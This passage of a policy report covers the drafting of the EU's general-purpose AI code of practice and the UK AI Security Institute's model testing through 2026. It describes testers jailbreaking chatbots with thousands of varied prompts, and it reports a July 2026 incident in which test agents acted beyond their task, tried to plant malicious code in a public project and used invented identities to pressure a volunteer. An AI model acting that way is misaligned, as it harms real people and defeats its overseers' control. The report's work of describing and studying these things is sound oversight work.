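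### What the work involved

Much of the work for allied governments was supplying expertise that officials lacked. Drafting the code of practice required people who could turn phrases in the AI Act, such as "systemic risk", into tests and procedures that companies could follow. According to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, the organization's staff contributed to all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts, drawing on guidance it had already published for developers. GovAI and LawAI had more direct roles, as vice-chair and legal adviser. A nonprofit with a few specialists could influence the code's wording in a way that it could not influence, say, an American executive order that officials wrote in private.

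Secondments let nonprofit employees work in a ministry or international body for a period while remaining employed by the nonprofit. GovAI increased the number of staff on secondment in 2025, including to the British technology ministry. It also had two people working on long-term forecasting at the OECD, the Paris-based organization of mostly rich countries. Secondments are a cheap way for the host to get expertise without matching industry pay. CFG's *AI Preparedness* lists hiring AI experts at close to industry pay among its six most urgent recommendations for Europe. But a ministry that uses secondments comes to rely on an outside group that also lobbies for particular policies, and it loses the expertise when the secondment ends.

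Fellowships work more slowly. GovAI runs three-month fellowships that combine a supervised research project with seminars and introductions to people in the field. About 60% of its former fellows are in a longer-term AI governance job a year later. In 2024, former fellows were working in the British technology ministry, the EU AI Office and the US Commerce Department. Applications to GovAI rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, and those to LawAI's main fellowship rose from 638 to 6,089. These increases suggest that a shortage of interested people did not limit growth, although many applicants had little experience of government.

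Other groups tried to influence politicians directly. ControlAI asked British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. They were a sensible target because the government had promised AI legislation but had not published a bill. GovAI preferred private discussions and expert events. In November 2025, it held a meeting in London to mark two years since the Bletchley summit. The speakers included the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, and Jade Leung, who was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

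CFG worked on a larger scale and on longer timelines. It designed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, with enough computing power to train frontier models under joint public control. The institution would also do safety research. Building it would make European governments less dependent on American developers, but would also add another frontier developer to the race. CFG promoted the idea in Brussels and at an AI exhibition in Washington, where it presented the project as globally integrated. It also tracked how regulators enforced the EU's existing digital laws, to show where the AI Act might be weak in practice.

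### Projects that began before Paris

Most of these projects started too early for the 2025 change in US policy to have caused them. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by Farrell and Emborg, researchers from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, explained the EU code to a general audience on July 3, 2024. That September, the European AI & Society Fund invited donors to discuss how they could help enforce the AI Act, after a study described in its *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*. On September 30, five weeks before the US election, the AI Office opened the drafting of the code with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that follows European media law.

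On October 10, 2024, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop on the frontier AI law that Britain's new Labour government was expected to propose. In November, GovAI and AISI ran a conference with 100 participants on the AI companies' Seoul commitments. By then, the independent chairs and vice-chairs of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Anderljung, had finished their first draft, which the Commission published on November 14 (European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024)). In January 2025, CFG published a blueprint for a CERN for AI, its second report on an idea that von der Leyen had raised the previous year.

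European legislation explains most of this activity better than American politics does. The AI Office needed help to finish the code before the Act's duties began in August 2025, and organizations with relevant expertise could see that their comments might end up in a text American companies would have to take seriously. The US change of course may have kept these organizations working on European policy, since a group that had intended to return to federal policy once the code was finished had less reason to do so.

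None of the annual reports from GovAI, LawAI or CFG gives Trump's policies as the reason for a new program, but this is weaker evidence than the dates. The reports are partly written for donors, and GovAI, a tax-exempt American charity that wanted to advise the administration, would have had little to gain by announcing that it had given up on the federal government. Staff may also have shifted their time between countries without a formal decision that a report would mention.

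The effect of American policy is easier to see in what people discussed. In June 2024, GovAI held a small meeting on Britain's role in international AI governance, where participants discussed what the goals should be and how Britain could contribute. When GovAI returned to the subject with the British Foreign Policy Group in September 2025, participants debated how Britain should deal with the United States, China and middle powers (other states with enough weight to influence AI policy), and considered whether Britain could mediate between Washington and Beijing.

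CFG made a similar argument for the EU after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the code of practice. It recommended promoting the code as a worldwide minimum for safety and forming a coalition with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, which it called "AI bridge powers". The proposed coalition did not include the United States, which had a leading role in most 2024 plans for international cooperation on AI safety.

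## The EU code of practice is written, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act sets safety and security duties for the most capable models but does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. European lawmakers left those details to a code of practice under Article 56. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way.

### How a voluntary code gained legal weight

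The AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described how the code could gain legal recognition. Once the drafters had finished, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess whether the code was adequate. The Commission could then give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a legal instrument for applying an existing law. If no adequate code existed when the duties began in August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. Even developers that disliked the process therefore had a reason to take part, since they might otherwise have faced rules they had not helped draft.

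The Commission and the Board found the code adequate. Metaverse Law, a law firm, dates the Commission's formal opinion to August 1, 2025, the day before the duties began. A signatory can now show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission focuses on checking whether it does so. A company that does not sign must prove compliance in another way. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's own measures with those in the code, so even a company that refuses to sign may be measured against the code.

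Following the code is not, however, conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The European Commission also maintains that the code adds no duties to those in the Act, which companies disputed throughout the drafting.

### The drafters and their thousand participants

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, and nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's announcement, republished by the news service IEU Monitoring (2024), gives their backgrounds. Yoshua Bengio, who was also chairing the international report on AI safety, led the group on technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, was the lead writer of that report and ran the KIRA Center, a policy nonprofit in Berlin. The other, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-founded AISI while advising the British technology secretary.

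Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, whose research includes making AI systems safe and reliable, chaired the group on risk assessment. He worked with Marta Ziosi, who studied standards for frontier AI at Oxford, and Alexander Zacherl, who had helped build AISI's research team. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies govern themselves. Her vice-chairs were GovAI's Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, who researched technical AI governance at Stanford.

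Most of the nine came from AI safety research or related policy work. Two had helped set up AISI and two were running the international report, so the same small group of people did much to shape the EU's rules, Britain's institute and the main scientific assessment.

The drafters had to take outside comments into account. Before the opening meeting, the AI Office had received almost 430 submissions to a public consultation, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). The Commission later raised its count of participants from nearly 1,000 to more than 1,400, and reported over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The participants included developers, businesses that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

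Developers had more access than the other participants. They could comment in the working groups like everyone else, but the chairs also invited them to separate workshops in each drafting round, the first on October 23, 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justified this by calling developers the code's "main addressees". The AI Office promised to share the workshop minutes with the other participants. The chairs needed to know what was technically feasible, and often only the developers could tell them, but the workshops also gave companies repeated chances to argue privately for weaker rules.

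The second draft appeared on December 19, 2024, five weeks after the first, and the third on March 11, 2025. Participants had four weeks, including Christmas, to comment on the second draft and less than three weeks to comment on the third. Small organizations must have struggled to keep up. The Commission had hoped to finish in April, then in May, but the final text did not appear until July 10, three weeks before the duties took effect.

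### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), contains ten commitments and applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover general-purpose models more broadly.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework describing how it will manage severe risks across its models. The framework sets out when the company will test a model during development, which results would be unacceptable, and which safeguards each level of danger requires. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest danger level any of its models has reached, and disclose whether any outside body, including a government, influences its decisions to proceed with a model. It gives the AI Office an unredacted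 copy of the framework and reviews the framework at least once a year after releasing a model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the chapter (METR 2025). It placed the document in the public domain, so a company without a large policy department could adapt it.

The developer then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model in this category:

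- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including cases where a model makes an attack much easier for a non-expert;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

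The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm might occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number. This is realistic given the state of the science, but it makes estimates from different companies hard to compare.

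For each compulsory risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before developing the model further, using it or releasing it. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had a similar structure and also let companies set their own thresholds. The code's main advance is that a regulator now reads the company's reasoning and can act under the law if that reasoning is poor.

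Outside experts who are financially independent of the developer must also test the model. A developer can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

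The security commitment is meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. At a minimum, a developer must plan for attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also guard against insider threats, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The chapter requires developers to consider other expected attackers but sets no explicit standard for resisting a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more than €1 million.

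The developer puts all of this into a model report for the AI Office. It must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and state what would invalidate that justification. It must also include all test results relevant to those risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a description of how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office therefore receives much of the information that Washington stopped requiring when Trump revoked Biden's order. It also receives a justification for each release, which Biden's order did not require.

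Companies must also report serious incidents. The first report is due within the following periods after a company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights law | 15 days |

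The remaining rules concern the company's organization. A senior manager who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development, and the company must not retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities. Some rules are lighter for small and medium-sized companies.

### One model goes through the process

Suppose an American developer wants to release a new model in Europe on October 1. In early June, its engineers calculate that training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and on June 8 the company notifies the Commission. It then has four weeks, until July 6, to approve its framework. If the release were planned for before July 20, the deadline would be two weeks before the release.

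The company sets three tiers for biological weapons. A model in the lowest tier adds little to what a beginner could find with a search engine. In the middle tier, it can guide a beginner through laboratory steps that normally require an experienced teacher. In the highest tier, it can help specialists make a known pathogen more dangerous. The company starts the middle tier at a score of 70% on a test of practical laboratory problems.

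During training, the company runs a short automated version of the test each time the computing power used doubles. In July the score jumps from 41% to 58%, so the company begins its full assessment early. Staff test a version of the model without its usual refusals, because an attacker might find a way around them. An outside team that includes biologists gets similar access for 20 business days, which is appropriate for most tests under the code. The company's staff get a score of 63%, and the outside team, which is better at drawing out the model's abilities, gets 66%.

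Both scores are below 70%, but the company has chosen an eight-point safety margin to allow for techniques that neither team tried. Since 66 plus 8 is 74, it must treat the model as having reached the middle tier. At that tier, its framework requires filters on dangerous biology questions and tighter protection of the weights. The company adds both, hires testers to attack the filters, and repeats the assessment. The testers rarely succeed, and the company concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does the same work for cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

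The model report is due by the release date. If the report is not finished and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve either report before the release. An official who thinks eight points is too small a margin would therefore probably object after the model had gone on sale.

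In January, criminals use the model to break into a company's customer records. The developer must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must also reconsider whether its justification for releasing the model still holds. Without the incident, the developer would normally have had to send the AI Office an updated model report by April, provided the model was still one of its most capable.

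The company chose the test, the 70% threshold and the eight-point margin. Another developer could, in good faith, have set the margin at three points and released the same model without the filters. The AI Office can question such choices, and comparing reports from several companies would help it identify outliers. But the code does not set a common threshold, so its strictness depends heavily on how well the AI Office evaluates the reports and how firmly it challenges them.

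### What changed between the drafts

The drafts became shorter and less prescriptive. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs described refining commitments, measures and key performance indicators. The indicators were meant to show whether a company had done what it promised, but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter. Fewer commitments do not necessarily mean weaker duties, since one commitment can cover several tasks. However, an outsider would have found it easier to check a company against fixed indicators than against words such as "appropriate".

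The final code kept much of what mattered most to safety groups. Developers must assess the risk of loss of control, as they must for biological weapons, even though the US government had left loss of control off CAISI's list the month before. Automated AI research, a separate risk in the first draft, now falls under loss of control and covers models that create or improve other AI systems. Developers must also try to prevent a model from deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. External testing is still the default, although the exceptions give developers some room to avoid it.

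Safety groups did worse on public disclosure. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information. Researchers and journalists will therefore see less than the AI Office does. Safety groups also did not obtain a requirement for official approval before release. The Act did not require such approval, so the drafters would have had trouble adding it to a code meant only to explain the Act.

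Industry pressed for a shorter and more flexible text. Google and Meta complained in early 2025 that the drafts went beyond the law, and copyright was as much in dispute as safety. In April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code as drafted, Bloomberg reported. Vance had promised this kind of pressure in Paris two months earlier. The US government did not stop the code. The text did become lighter in some respects, but the companies and many working group participants were asking for changes at the same time, so it is hard to attribute any particular deletion to US pressure.

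Two analyses help assess whether the industry's complaints were fair. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing voluntarily. Where the two overlap, signing requires fairly little new work from a company, though it makes the practice harder to drop. In support of the complaints, Latham & Watkins, a law firm with corporate clients, argued in *EU AI Act* that the code's detailed rules on compliance and audit might conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. The firm also noted that the criteria for reporting a serious incident remained unclear, which gives developers some leeway.

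In a statement republished on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but they thought it insufficient on its own. They asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and recommended copying AISI's recruitment methods, which included higher pay and trips to California to find candidates. They also asked for a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a team to follow developments at the frontier, a task that was "nobody's job" at the AI Office.

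The chairs, who had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, up from a handful when the Act passed. Unless the Commission adjusted the threshold or made it easier for companies to contest their classification, the AI Office could spend its time on reports about fairly ordinary models. The chairs suggested revising the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Commission has promised a review at least that often, but signatories must agree to any new version.

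### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil society groups protested that the third draft had moved fundamental rights and child protection to an optional appendix. The first draft had included large-scale discrimination among its main systemic risks. The third required developers to assess only the four risks now on the compulsory list and let them decide whether to consider the others. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act made a similar complaint to the Commission. The Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, and they did not think a voluntary code should narrow it.

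The drafters' answer rests on another part of the same definition, which says that a systemic risk under the Act must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The chairs called this the core of the definition in their statement. A hiring tool can discriminate, and an image generator can produce child abuse material, without being close to the most advanced models. Help with designing a new pathogen is much more closely tied to a model's capabilities. The chapter also notes that other EU laws complement it, so leaving a harm off the compulsory list does not make it legal.

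The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. Developers must now consider risks to fundamental rights for every model, drawing on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They must describe this process in the model report. They must also report serious incidents involving a breach of fundamental rights law.

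The two groups of risks are still unequal. A developer has to assess the danger of cyberattacks whatever it thinks of the evidence, but it can examine discrimination and conclude that the risk from its model is not systemic, in which case it does not have to set tiers or commission outside tests for that risk. The critics were right that this gives companies discretion over harms that are already common, while loss of control remains largely a future danger. But the drafters' reading of the Act is reasonable, and a longer compulsory list would have spread a small AI Office more thinly. The dispute also reflects the drafters' backgrounds, since experts on extreme risks led much of the drafting and the four compulsory risks are largely the ones their field had studied for years.

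### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

- **American companies with earlier safety commitments:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Other signatories:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

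In April the European Commission listed 28 signatories. Eight small organizations have since left the list and one has joined, but no major developer has changed its position. The total is a weak measure of safety, because a company can sign without having a model that poses systemic risk. A better measure is how many of the nine American companies that made the Seoul commitments have signed. Six signed the whole code, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta and Inflection AI are not on the list. No Chinese developer has signed.

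Some companies signed the code despite reservations about it or the Act. Google warned when it signed that both could slow the development of AI in Europe. Mistral, the leading French developer, had joined other European companies weeks earlier in asking the Commission to postpone parts of the Act. Both companies evidently valued a predictable relationship with the regulator enough to sign. The Commission had made signing easier by promising not to treat incomplete adherence as a broken commitment during the first year. The AI Office now chairs a taskforce of signatories to help them apply the code consistently.

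xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the code's copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the European rules harmful to innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. For safety policy this was a useful result, since xAI took on the same commitments about severe risks as OpenAI and Anthropic.

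Meta refused the entire code on July 18, eight days after its publication, according to Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Some of this uncertainty was real, since the criteria for incident reports were unclear. Under the Act, Meta still had to assess and reduce systemic risks for any upper-tier model it offered in Europe, and to persuade the AI Office that its own methods were good enough.

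## The UK AI Security Institute as evaluator, 2025 to 2026

The EU code's drafters wanted the AI Office to copy AISI's recruitment methods, which had brought experienced AI researchers into the British government. AISI's weakness is that no British law obliges a developer to hand over a model, so it can examine an American system before release only if the company agrees. Leading American developers did agree during 2025 and the first half of 2026, and AISI published detailed evidence about what their models could do. In September 2026, the White House asked two of these developers to wait before giving AISI access.

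### Staff, money and computing power

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, called AISI the best-funded agency in the world for testing the most advanced models.

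The government announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice AISI's existing annual budget.

Ministers can change what AISI does without new legislation, as Kyle did in 2025. AISI's place in government may also be shifting. By October 2026 a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was publishing the AI minister's speeches, including *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* by Narayan (2026), but at the end of November AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department.

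### Access by agreement

AISI obtains unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. By April 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The government also signed broader memoranda with all three leading American developers during 2025. Anthropic signed first, in February, and DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the company would work with DSIT through AISI. OpenAI signed in July. IT Pro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* described the deal as a possible basis for expanding OpenAI's existing work with AISI.

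The third agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), shows how little the government can insist on. Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on capabilities, economic effects and new security risks. The text does not define "priority", list the models, promise access before release or set a minimum time for testing. The memorandum lasts 36 months, but it is voluntary and not legally binding, so Google could stop sharing models at any time without breaking any law.

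The same document covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service and a version of Google's Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. DSIT stated that the agreement would neither help nor harm Google in bids for public contracts. But as with Anthropic, Britain could become a customer of a company whose models it tests. That prospect gives Google a reason to cooperate, but it could make ministers less willing to quarrel with the company over an alarming result.

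AISI has sometimes had much deeper access than the memorandum describes. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the model that OpenAI used to monitor conversations for danger, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Testers with this access can find out which layer of protection stopped a request and look for a way around it, while an ordinary customer sees only that the request failed.

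AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. Developers have a practical reason to take part, since they get skilled attackers who report what they find rather than sell it or post it online.

### What the findings changed

AISI's work has had its clearest effect on safeguards. According to Burges Salmon, its repeated attacks on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent exposed more than a dozen weaknesses in protections against biological misuse. OpenAI responded by changing the products, how it enforces its usage policies, and how it trains its classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges. AISI credited Anthropic with sharing non-public tools and details of its safeguards for similar work.

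*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes how AISI's testers work. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make a biological weapon, they used software to send it thousands of varied prompts until it complied. They took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said developers "actually strengthen their system with us".

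These repairs fix real weaknesses, but they do not make a model secure. AISI had found major gaps in every leading system it had tested, and it had routinely got past Claude's safeguards in 2024. Fixing a known weakness forces an attacker to find another, which may take longer or require more skill. AISI's results are therefore better evidence of how much effort it takes to misuse a model than of whether someone could do it.

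None of these cases shows AISI's findings delaying a release. The closest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws across global networks. AISI published its assessment six days after the announcement, so the publication cannot have caused Anthropic's decision. AISI may have warned the company privately beforehand, but the decision would still have been Anthropic's. AISI does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

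### Testing Mythos on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s most prominent test of 2026 was of Mythos Preview. No other government body outside the United States then had access to the model for safety testing. AISI began with "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of data. It reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

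Each such task tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to combine many skills over hours or weeks. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it.

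The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI tested a later saved version of the same model, which completed them in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported both results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer Mythos also completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

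Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If two versions were equally capable, a gap at least as wide as three successes versus six would arise by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because earlier models had not finished that range. Even three successes in ten are serious for a defender, since an attacker who can run the model cheaply can keep trying.

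AISI's figures also bear on whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) set out the skeptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also equalled the April version of Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert more than two working days. But this is better evidence that Mythos was unexceptional than that it was harmless, because two companies' models could now complete the attack.

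The AI Security Institute (AISI) drew a different lesson from the May results, that capabilities can jump without the launch of a new model. This is a problem for pre-deployment testing, because a government that examines a model in April may know little about the version customers are using in June unless the developer keeps sending updates. AISI received the newer checkpoint, but its published agreement with Google DeepMind includes no commitment to keep sending updates.

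The amount spent on a test also affects its result. AISI measures effort in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and it plotted progress on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens. A model with a small allowance may stop before it finds a route that it would have found with more tokens. In a research briefing that July, AISI warned that cheaper tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate cyber risks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A smaller institute with the same access but less money for tokens could therefore run the same range and underestimate the risk.

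### The July 2026 incident

In July, while AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, some of its test agents began to act against real people and organizations. The exercise involved seven models and 122 runs, 43 of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

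According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

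The figures imply that about nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or roughly one in five, went outside the test. This is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also misconfigured some of the instructions, which led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task by permitted means. In other runs, however, an agent had the information it needed and still went outside the test.

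AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the exercise was fictional. AISI still called this the clearest case it had seen of autonomy and deception appearing in the real world without specific prompting. Seven months earlier, its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and no harmful or spontaneous behavior, as Greenberg reported for DIGIT.

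The incident also exposed faults in AISI's methods. The behavior began on July 25, but staff noticed it only on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had not set up live monitoring of the test, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved. Because AISI had given the agents internet access, they could reach outside systems without breaking out of their sandbox, the environment that isolated them from AISI's other systems.

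AISI has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It is also reviewing past tests for similar behavior that staff may have missed. Press accounts such as Scientific American's draw on AISI's own findings, so AISI's planned review with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would be the first outside check on them. The government has set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

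AISI deserves some credit despite its failure in July. It found behavior that matters to every government, told the people affected and published its own mistakes. But its usefulness depends on developers trusting it with versions of their models that have fewer protections than the public ones, and a company that wanted to share less could now cite that failure as a reason.

### Research, grants and the charge of a narrower remit

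Critics could reasonably conclude that the UK government narrowed AISI's remit when it excluded bias and freedom of speech in 2025. AISI's list of research areas supports that conclusion, since it covers cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience, but not discrimination.

The charge is wrong if it means that AISI studied only threats from criminals and hostile states. AISI also researches alignment, which concerns how reliably systems behave as their developers intend, and control, which concerns how people can oversee systems that do not. It also studies whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI systems that build their successors without human involvement. They told him there was "no reliable evidence"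 that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The AI Security Institute's new name describes its testing of weapons and cyber risks well but the rest of its research poorly, since some of that work falls outside any ordinary meaning of security. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced joint research on how AI affects economic activity and the labor market. The two organizations also planned to study ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and Google DeepMind (2025) added research on the social and emotional effects of AI systems.

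AISI also pays for work by outside researchers. Its largest announced scheme, the Alignment Project, combines public money with contributions from a coalition of partners. In February 2026 AISI announced the first grantees, along with new partners who had brought total funding to £27 million. This is large relative to AISI's annual budget of £66 million, though the grants may be spread over more than one year.

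The grants give Britain a role that depends less on American consent. A university team can study alignment theory or experiment on models with published weights even if no developer shares an unreleased system. But it cannot check whether its methods work on the newest private model, or make a developer adopt them.

### When a company withholds a model

The limits of AISI's voluntary access to models became public in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarized in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg,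 whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organizations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model. De Zoete acknowledged the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that AISI still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

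British ministers could not fine Anthropic or order it to hand over the model. If a company puts a model on public sale, AISI can still test it as a customer, but without the internal tools or the versions with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was not on public sale, so AISI could not do even that. This is a serious gap for security testing, because developers are most likely to restrict the models whose capabilities worry them most.

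The episode may have been short. On October 12 Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and was working with the US government. He did not name all the models, so it is unclear from the announcement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Narayan also conceded that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In November Burnham was still asking companies for openness and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

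### AISI and CAISI

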